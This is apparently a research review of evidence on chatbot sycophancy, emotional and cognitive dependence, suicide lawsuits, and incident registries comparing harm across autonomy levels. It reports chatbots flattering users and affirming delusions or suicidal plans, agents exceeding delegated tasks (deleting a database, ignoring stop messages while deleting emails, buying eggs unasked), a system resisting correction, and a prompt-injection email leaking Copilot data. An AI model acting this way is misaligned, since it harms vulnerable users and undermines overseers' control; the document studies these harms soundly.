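The best-known experiments are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than humans did, on average. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the posters' actions in 51% of those cases.

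Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where forum readers had blamed them, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic condition differed from the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

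| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from AI or a human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed these effects significantly, although people trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI. An AI label or a more neutral style is therefore unlikely to protect users.

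Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% better and were about 13% more willing to use the same source again. The second result is the evidence for "dependence" in the paper's title, but it is weak evidence because people can want to return to an adviser without depending on them.

A more serious limitation is that every participant received either affirmation or criticism. Perhaps the critical chatbot made people more willing to apologize than they would otherwise have been, while the sycophantic one changed little. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

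Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group that didn't talk to a chatbot, although they studied different kinds of decisions. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of thirty, such as choosing investments, forecasting stock prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to the decision.

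The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made their answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. The more sycophantic version moderated people less, but still didn't push them further apart than having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

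The two sets of results may be compatible. A chatbot discussing investments can mention risks that the user hadn't considered, and this information may help the user more than the flattery harms them. When a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot has only one person's account of it, and Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. We should probably worry more about sycophancy in personal advice than on questions where the model has information of its own.

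The experiments also differ on whether users want sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot, but it affirmed people only about as often as commercial models did. People may like the amount of validation they already get without wanting more. If so, that would limit how much competition worsens sycophancy, but companies would have little reason to reduce it.

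### Measurements of 2026 models

Some older tests of sycophancy are now too easy to be informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran three of them on four models using two ways of prompting, and 22 of the 24 combinations showed no sycophancy. Newer tests use longer conversations, where the problem is far from solved.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user send five messages to each of eight models. The user might repeat a request, mention personal distress or claim authority. In one scenario, someone anxious about a performance review presses for help justifying manipulated test data. A model failed if it changed its position under pressure without good new evidence, flattered the user or recommended something the facts didn't support.

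With ordinary instructions, the failure rate ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. About 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the model's first reply, so a one-question test would have missed most of them. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth and tried them on four models.

| Model | Failures with ordinary instructions | Failures with instructions for accuracy and warmth |
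|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |

Instructions that stressed only accuracy reduced sycophancy even more, to 7.4% for Gemini, but they often made the models cold. In scenarios that tested emotional support, Gemini's rate of ignoring or misrepresenting what users had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A company that measured only sycophancy would have called this a success, even though some distressed users might have found the responses hard to bear.

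These rates don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to apply pressure. They also wrote two versions of each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one, which may have made DeepSeek look worse than the other models. About two thirds of the failures were minor, such as a flattering clause that didn't change the advice. The researchers wrote the combined instructions to do well on their own test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

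Newer models aren't reliably less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and found no clear trend over time.

### Emotional and cognitive dependence

A user depends on a chatbot when it displaces other people or the user's own abilities. Someone who uses one every day may not depend on it. For example, a translator may use one for eight hours at work and forget about it at home.

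*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) measures emotional dependence by how distressed people feel when separated from the chatbot and how much they believe they need it. Cognitive dependence is reliance on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving, perhaps with a loss of confidence in one's own judgment. A widow who talks only to a chatbot because it comforts her is emotionally dependent. A manager who can't answer an email without asking a chatbot what his opinion should be is cognitively dependent, even if he feels no affection for it.

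Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They are more concerned about people losing the skills they need to understand the world and act on their own values. In the most severe cases of reliance they found, users consulted Claude before almost every action, even to decide whether to shower or eat first.

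### Trials that lasted for weeks

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, tested whether the way people use a chatbot affects loneliness and dependence. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any topic the person liked.

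On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Comparisons between groups are more informative. For the same amount of daily use, people in the voice groups became less emotionally dependent than those who used text, and the engaging-voice group was the least dependent. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. These results count against the view that a more human-seeming chatbot always makes people more dependent.

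People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialized less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. This is the trial's most worrying result, but longer use may not have caused it, because participants chose how long to talk, from about one minute a day to almost 28. Fang and colleagues controlled for people's scores at the start, but someone could still have lost a job in the second week, become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

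Among heavier users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones. Fang and colleagues suggest this could be a form of cognitive dependence, in which people increasingly turn to the chatbot for advice and decisions. If so, looking only for romantic or therapeutic conversations would miss some people at risk.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed 183 people who spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either texting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant effect on social health or relationships overall. People who wanted more social connection tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a larger effect on their relationships. That measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, so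 it doesn't show that Replika damaged their relationships.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted models' internal activity to vary how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. People generally found the relationship-seeking versions more appealing at first. With repeated use, that appeal faded, while people warmed to versions that avoided a relationship. Very strong relationship-seeking put people off. Single-conversation experiments like those of Cheng and colleagues may therefore overestimate how much people will want to return.

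Companions can also help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports experiments in which talking to one temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer helped more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had briefly met in person first. The effects may be worse over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people, but the link doesn't show which came first.

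### What happens in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used Claude to classify the conversations and summarize common patterns, so no person had to read them. They studied "disempowerment", which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgments that aren't truly one's own, or acting against one's own values.

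About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented facts. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

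In some of the severe cases, Claude told people they were right about being under surveillance, or that they were prophets. Claude rarely invented false information. Usually the user asked for validation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. In other cases, Claude judged people it knew only from the user's description, such as a partner it called toxic or narcissistic.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that potential distortion had become actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample), users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018% (about 270), users seemed to have taken actions that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it immediately. They found no actual cases of distorted value judgments, but a person whose values had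 changed might not notice or mention it.

The true rates could be higher, because many people would never return to tell Claude about their regrets, or lower, because the classifier makes mistakes. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. The study also can't show what would have happened without Claude. Someone who believed the police were following him might have found the same encouragement on an internet forum.

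Among the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Deaths, delusions and the lawsuits

Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives. Their complaints are accusations written by one side, but they often quote conversations that outsiders would otherwise never see.

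In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in federal court in Florida in October 2024, Megan Garcia alleges that her 14-year-old son became attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a fictional character, withdrew from his family, and died by suicide shortly after a final exchange with it. She argues that the company made its characters seem like real people and failed to protect children. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot caused his death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others, which left the question of cause undecided.

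*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, concerns a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and discussed methods with him. OpenAI denied responsibility in November. It said he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, got around its safeguards, and was directed by it to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that month, four over suicides and three over people who say ChatGPT led them into delusions or other psychological crises.

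At the start of 2026, no court had decided whether ChatGPT had caused any of these deaths. Later rulings or settlements may have changed the status of the OpenAI cases.

Other evidence makes some of the alleged behavior plausible. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that Moore and colleagues found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who suffered psychological harm. But it is easier to establish what a chatbot wrote than what someone would have done if the chatbot had written something else.

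### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Distressed people may seek out chatbots. A depressed teenager might talk to one at 3 a.m. because nobody else is awake, and his long conversations would then be a sign of his depression, not its cause. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases were more common among vulnerable users, which fits this explanation but could also mean that vulnerable people are easier to harm.

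Chatbots have so many users that some will die by suicide soon after using one, even if it has no effect on them. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had the same rate, about 108,000 of them would die by suicide a year, or about 2,000 a week. A list of users who died therefore can't show that ChatGPT makes suicide more likely. But a real effect could also be hard to see. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause about 1,080 extra deaths a year, which national statistics might not reveal.

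Lawsuits over chatbots don't capture their benefits, such as persuading someone to call a doctor. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that chatbot use can reduce loneliness and even help prevent suicide. If chatbots prevent more deaths than they contribute to, withdrawing them could do more harm than good.

Random assignment deals with the first of these problems, since distressed people are equally likely to end up in either group. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that sycophancy can change people's judgment regardless of who seeks it out, and the effect held across the personal traits the researchers measured. But researchers can't ethically expose people in crisis to a chatbot that may encourage them, so the experiments used everyday conflicts.

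The longer trials are also too small to detect rare harms. About 90 people used Replika in Guingrich and Graziano's trial. If Replika seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a 91% chance that none of them was harmed. Their result is good evidence against a large average effect over three weeks, but it provides very little evidence about suicide or psychosis.

Vulnerable people seek out chatbots, but that also doesn't excuse a chatbot that treats them badly. People in crisis call a suicide hotline because they are already in danger, and we would still blame a volunteer who told a caller not to confide in his family. Helping one person also doesn't justify harming another when the company could avoid the harm. Pulipaka and colleagues' results suggest that developers can make chatbots much less sycophantic while keeping them warm, so users may not have to give up comfort to get better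 advice.

There is fairly strong evidence that sycophancy can worsen people's judgment in personal conflicts. Chatbots have probably also made some crises worse, because they have agreed with delusions and suicidal plans, which is dangerous. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how many deaths chatbots have caused or prevented.

### Memory, availability, persona and vulnerability

Memory probably contributes to these harms, since stored profiles made several models more likely to agree with users, but it is hard to say how much. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory may matter more for attachment. Sharma and colleagues describe people who wrote "memory files" to preserve a chatbot partner's identity across conversations, so a user who wants a lasting relationship can supply some of the persistence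 a product lacks.

Constant availability is a plausible cause of dependence, because a chatbot can answer 300 messages in a night, far more than a friend would. Some of the most dependent Claude users were distressed by message limits, and about a quarter of conversations showing moderate or severe reliance involved people whose other support had collapsed. But none of these trials varied availability. A company could test this effect by randomly giving some consenting users a daily time limit, then checking whether they spent more time with other people or switched to another chatbot.

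The evidence on persona is mixed. Guingrich and Graziano's results suggest that seeing a chatbot as humanlike matters. But in Fang and colleagues' trial, the engaging voice was associated with less dependence than text, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a warm tone didn't strengthen the effects of sycophancy. What a chatbot says about a user's behavior may matter more than how human it sounds.

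User vulnerability is among the factors most clearly associated with harm. In Claude conversations, both potential and actual distortion were more common when users showed more signs of vulnerability, attachment or dependence, and when they treated Claude more as an authority. Companies can't remove vulnerability as they can remove a tool, but they can look for signs of it and make the model respond more carefully. They should protect other users too, because Cheng and colleagues found effects in a fairly ordinary group of adults.

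Autonomy doesn't seem necessary for any of these harms. In the trials and experiments, people started the conversations and read the replies. Wang and colleagues describe a two-hour conversation in 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and insisted that he didn't love his wife. The journalist could have closed the window at any time, but that option may offer little protection to someone who has come to depend on a chatbot.

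The people who sent messages Claude had drafted show how little a human check can achieve. They could read each message before sending it, much as a user approves an agent's actions, but some sent the messages word for word and later felt that someone else had written them. If Claude had sent the messages itself, its greater autonomy would not have changed the result for these people, but the result would have been worse for anyone who would have reread the message and decided not to send it.

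Autonomy could make dependence worse if a companion chatbot chose when to contact its user. A chatbot that texts a lonely man whenever he has been silent for a few hours gives him less chance to miss other people and call one of them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same chatbot and letting it start conversations in only one group.

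## What incident records show about autonomy and harm

Much of the evidence about autonomy and severe harm has to come from past incidents. Three studies from 2026 classified incidents by how autonomous the system was. In one, 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems involved realized harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. Most of this difference seems to come from how incidents become public, which makes it weaker evidence that autonomy is dangerous than it first appears.

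### A registry of agent failures

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of failures, attacks and security flaws that involved AI agents and became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They found 602 candidates in incident databases, security advisories, court records, news reports and other sources, then merged those that described the same event.

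Kumar and colleagues separated realized harm from demonstrated dangers. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data even if the user never clicked on anything in it. Kumar and colleagues recorded this as a demonstrated danger because nobody documented harm to a customer. They recorded the Replit agent's deletion of a database as realized harm.

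Each system received one of four autonomy levels, based on what it did in the incident rather than how its maker advertised it. Copilot was classed as an assistant because it retrieved the email during an exchange the user had started. Replit's agent was semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a task the user had delegated. A bot that kept choosing and publishing posts with nobody checking them first was fully autonomous. The remaining level, approval-gated, covers systems that ask for explicit confirmation before a consequential step.

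A generative system acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of these (24%) involved realized harm. The table divides these records by how they became public. "Real use" means attacks or attempted attacks on deployed systems, plus failures without an attacker. "Research" means security flaws reported so the vendor could fix them, plus researchers' demonstrations.

| Level of autonomy | Realized harm, all records | Realized harm, real use | Realized harm, research |
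|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 1 of 76 (1%) |
| Approval-gated | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 of 23 (0%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 (77%) | 0 of 117 (0%) |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 (91%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |

At every level of autonomy, records from real use usually involve harm, and records from research almost never do. Only 7 of the 83 records about assistants come from real use, compared with 33 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. The share of assistant records that involve actual harm is low mainly because security researchers have published so many flaws in assistants before anyone was hurt.

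### Confounding and standardization

This is an example of confounding. A third factor, how an incident became public, makes autonomy and harm seem more closely related than they are. This factor differs between levels of autonomy and almost determines whether the record involves harm.

Standardization is one way to adjust for this. It asks what each level's share of realized harm would be if every level had the same mix of records. Across all 336 records, 28% came from real use and 72% from research. With that mix, the share for assistants would be

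**0.28 × 86% + 0.72 × 1% ≈ 25%**

The same calculation gives 28% for approval-gated systems, 22% for semi-autonomous systems and 31% for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues standardized the full catalogue of 487 records, keeping all four routes to publicity separate, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45% for the four levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest. Their figures are higher because a larger part of the full catalogue comes from real use. In both calculations, the share no longer rises steeply with autonomy and is lowest for semi-autonomous systems.

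Kumar and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the adjusted figures, partly because the approval-gated group has so few records from real use. A more serious problem is that if autonomy makes systems fail more often in real use, autonomous systems will have more of those records, and giving every level the same mix of records would hide that effect. Similarly, a study of people with lung cancer might find that smokers and non-smokers die at similar rates, but that wouldn't show that smoking is harmless, because smoking is one reason people get lung cancer. So the registry gives us little reason to believe that autonomy multiplies harm by six or seven, but it can't show that autonomy adds no danger.

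The overall share of records involving realized harm also depends heavily on who publishes. One security research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding that site would raise the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources would raise it to 40%. A single researcher who finds many flaws before attackers do can therefore make agents look less harmful.

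Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest. This could have influenced which incidents they collected and how they labeled them. But the company would presumably benefit from a finding that autonomous agents are especially harmful, and the researchers argue that their data don't support that finding.

### When a person acts on the output

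Realized harm occurred in 31 of the 36 records (86%) where a person acted on what the AI had produced, and in 124 of the 380 (33%) where the agent itself acted. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that harm becomes more likely when a person acts on the AI's output than when the AI acts directly.

A better explanation is that people rarely report bad advice that nobody followed. A security flaw in an agent can enter the registry even if no attacker has used it, whereas a wrong answer usually becomes an incident only after someone has relied on it. The registry also leaves out most harm from chat-only systems, because a record must involve something specific to agents, such as tools, retrieval or delegated authority. The 31 cases show that a person's involvement often fails to prevent harm, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

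The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them caused harm. The failures include destructive commands, posts that nobody had asked the system to publish, and errors in controlling physical machines. Kumar and colleagues compared these with InjecAgent, a widely used test with 1,054 cases. Every InjecAgent case contains instructions that an attacker has planted, so an agent could pass them all and still delete the wrong folder when no attacker is involved.

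### Similar failures at low and high autonomy

Wang and colleagues excluded demonstrations and counted only incidents in which a deployed system had failed or caused harm. They started with 3,754 records in two public repositories, searched for those involving agents, and checked each candidate against its sources, which left 695 incidents.

The researchers coded autonomy as low if the user took part in each contribution the system made, and as high if the system took the lead while the user delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. This puts an agent that waits for approval in the same group as one that reports only when it has finished. The coding was very consistent, however. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents, and their agreement on autonomy was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

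Autonomy was low in 453 incidents and high in 242. Wang and colleagues identified 12 types of failure, all of which occurred at both levels. An incident could involve several types. The table gives the percentage of incidents at each level that involved each type, so the columns can be compared despite their different totals.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| System exceeds what the user delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
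| Users can't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Nobody notices an error before it has further effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Users don't know they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the system | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| No chance to stop a visible failure in time | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Behavior drifts over repeated use | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
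| Emotional or cognitive dependence | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |
| Permission extends beyond its original purpose | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Affected people can't repair the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Users can't see what the system is doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |

High- and low-autonomy systems differ most clearly in failures that nobody had time to stop. Of the 60 such incidents, 54 involved high autonomy. At one financial firm, an agent received a request that sounded like routine administration and exported 45,000 customer records. The firm had no approval step before the export, and its log recorded the operation only after the data had left. Low-autonomy systems can also leave no time to intervene if their output goes straight to the public. For example, Apple Intelligence notified people that a darts player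 had won a championship before the final had taken place.

Dependence shows the opposite pattern, with 49 of 54 incidents involving systems with low autonomy. One of the other five involved a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months. On his fatal trip, the system was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. People can therefore become dependent on autonomous systems too, and in this case the driver's dependence removed the human supervision that was supposed to make the system safe.

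Systems exceeded what users had delegated in the same share of incidents at both levels of autonomy, but the consequences could differ. A student asked the image generator Playground AI to make her photo look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The picture was insulting, but she could discard it. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen, so the journalist had already paid about $31 for them.

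Low autonomy didn't guarantee that anyone would notice a mistake. The consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report containing invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. People could have read the report before it was published, but an academic outside the firm found the errors afterward.

### Do safeguards only change the kind of failure?

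Wang and colleagues argue that lowering autonomy changes how a deployment fails but not whether it fails. Their data can't support the second part. They selected only incidents in which something went wrong, so an approval step that prevented 99 deletions and missed one would appear in their collection once, as a failure.

All 12 types occur at both levels, which is also less surprising than it sounds. The types are broad, and Wang and colleagues developed them from a set of incidents in which two thirds involved low autonomy. They acknowledge that they might have divided failures differently if their collection had included more autonomous agents.

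Some differences in the table are true almost by definition. High autonomy means fewer points of human involvement, and people have no time to intervene in a failure if none of those points comes before the damage. The link between high autonomy and having no time to intervene confirms that the categories make sense, but it doesn't measure how much harm results. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and most of those involving high autonomy are from the later years, so some of the differences may come from newer products or changes in what journalists report.

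The table is more useful for choosing remedies. A confirmation step could have stopped the export of customer records, but it would not help someone who has stopped seeing friends because a chatbot is always available. For agents, a control also has to work while the system is running. An alignment director at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent deleting emails from her inbox and repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the process.

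### Cars, robots and chatbots

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the AI Incident Database to study what stops harmful systems. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents, and Perez set rules for resolving their disagreements. Of the 1,213 incidents left after excluding cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 883 involved non-agentic systems, 210 involved systems that assisted a human decision, and 120 involved "agentic" systems. Perez uses "agentic" for systems that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with limited human supervision, which is close to what "autonomous" means here.

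Physical safety was at stake in 81 of the 120 agentic incidents. But self-driving cars count as agentic, and a car can injure someone because it is heavy and moves fast on public roads. Perez lists the kinds of system involved in 30 agentic incidents in which nobody had the technical means to stop the system: 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. The link between autonomy and physical harm may therefore be due in large part to affordances. An agent that sorts digital photos could be as autonomous as a robotaxi, but it could not hit a pedestrian.

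Chatbots also caused physical harm by influencing what people did. Perez found 51 incidents of physical harm in which stopping the system would have required technology that didn't exist. Chatbots and other conversational systems accounted for 18 of them, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice, compared with 15 for vehicles and 9 for robots. The 51 incidents are only some of the physical harms in the database, so they don't show that chatbots hurt more people than cars do. But a safety rule that considered only systems able to act physically would miss the largest group of these incidents.

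Someone or something stopped the system in 32% of agentic incidents, compared with 18% of non-agentic ones. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines pose greater risks. It may also be easier to suspend one company's permit to test cars, as California did with Pony.ai in 2021, than to remove every copy of a deepfake.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting an attempt to stop it. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. This gives little support to the argument that systems already resist correction often, and one of the two examples is a chatbot. However, the record is a poor guide to what more capable systems would do, because half the incidents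 date from 2024 or earlier and Perez used a copy of the database from May 2026, before the serious incidents with unreleased models that July.

The label for autonomy is the least reliable of the descriptive labels in Perez's data. In about 80% of incidents, the two models gave the same label for what had stopped the system, but their labels for how autonomous it was matched less often. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models' labels had matched, deliberately choosing harder and higher-stakes ones, and five needed correcting. Only 120 incidents were labelled agentic, so a few mistakes could matter. If 30 of the 883 non-agentic incidents belonged in the agentic group and none of them involved physical safety, the share of agentic incidents involving physical safety would fall from 68% to 54%.

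### What gets reported

Autonomous systems account for 10% of the incidents in Perez's study and 35% in the study by Wang and colleagues. Of the 336 registry records in which a generative system acted, 68% involved semi-autonomous or fully autonomous systems. The studies differ mainly in which incidents they selected. Perez included deepfakes, defamation and biased software, Wang and colleagues searched for agents, and Kumar and colleagues required a mechanism specific to agents. The studies also aren't fully independent, since all three drew on incident databases.

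A harm enters these collections only if someone notices it, connects it with an AI system and makes it public. When an agent deletes a company's database, it leaves a log and the owner notices the loss. Someone who quarrels with his brother after a chatbot flatters him may never realize that the chatbot contributed. Incident records probably miss a larger share of harms like his, which would make autonomous systems look worse by comparison. But companies also have reasons to hide what their own agents do, and Wang and colleagues note that failures caught inside an organization rarely become public. So we can't be sure which kind of system has more of its harms left out of the records.

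Kumar and colleagues point out that people seldom report controls that worked, so the records also miss successes. They also give each event one record regardless of how many people it affected, which hides much of the effect of scale. A flaw in a popular product can count the same as one person's lost files. The coding tool Lovable, for example, generated a faulty security check in more than 170 applications, one of which exposed the records of 18,697 users.

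Incident records can't yet show whether another axis would predict harm better than autonomy does, because they lack too much of the information needed for the comparison. All 487 records in the registry list the agent's access to tools as unknown, and 390 have no information about whether safeguards worked. Too few sources describe reversibility for Kumar and colleagues to analyze it. The two repositories that Wang and colleagues used don't record a system's level of autonomy, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether there was a checkpoint.

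### Incidents without a denominator

Even a complete list of harms would not give a rate of harm. For that, we also need an exposure denominator, the total number of uses, users or miles in which harm could have occurred. The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

**reported incidents = N × h × d**

N is the number of uses, h is the chance that a use causes harm, and d is the chance that the harm enters the database. We want to compare h for different systems, but a database gives only the product N × h × d. For example, Perez reports 120 agentic incidents and 883 non-agentic ones. The table shows how the comparison changes with different invented values of N and d.

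| Use of non-agentic systems | Reporting of harms | Agentic systems' rate of harm, relative to non-agentic systems |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to agentic use | Equally likely | 0.14 times as high |
| 100 times agentic use | Equally likely | 13.6 times as high |
| 100 times agentic use | 10 times as likely for agentic systems | 1.4 times as high |
| 100 times agentic use | 50 times as likely for agentic systems | 0.27 times as high |

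The 1,213 incidents are consistent with agentic systems being much safer or much more dangerous than non-agentic ones. Collecting more incidents wouldn't show which is true unless someone also estimated how often the systems were used and how many harms went unreported. Aviation has had a similar problem for decades. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA collects voluntary reports of aviation safety problems but states that they can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur.

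Anthropic's scores for nearly a million tool calls have the opposite gap, because they come with a denominator but no count of realized harm.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Self-driving cars are an exception because companies can count the miles they drive. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo's published rate through June 2026 is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020.

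An incident database that listed all 180 crashes but not the miles driven could make Waymo's cars look very dangerous, because they operate in the physical world with nobody in the driver's seat and each crash injured someone. The crash rate per mile gives the opposite impression.

The result depends on a fair benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) matched human crashes to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location. For its current figures, Waymo also adjusts for how much it drives in riskier parts of each city, and for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large.

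Waymo has a stake in these figures, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, found similar results. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, although few crashes occurred there.

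The raw crash reports would have been misleading because companies used to have to report very minor events, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. IIHS estimated that only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes with automation engaged were serious enough that a person would be likely to report them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind these results, cites such differences in reporting as a main reason why comparisons are hard.

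Waymo is also the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox. Cruise had 50 crashes that people would normally report, and Zoox had 10. Zoox might have been much safer than Cruise, or it might have driven less.

### What the driving comparison leaves out

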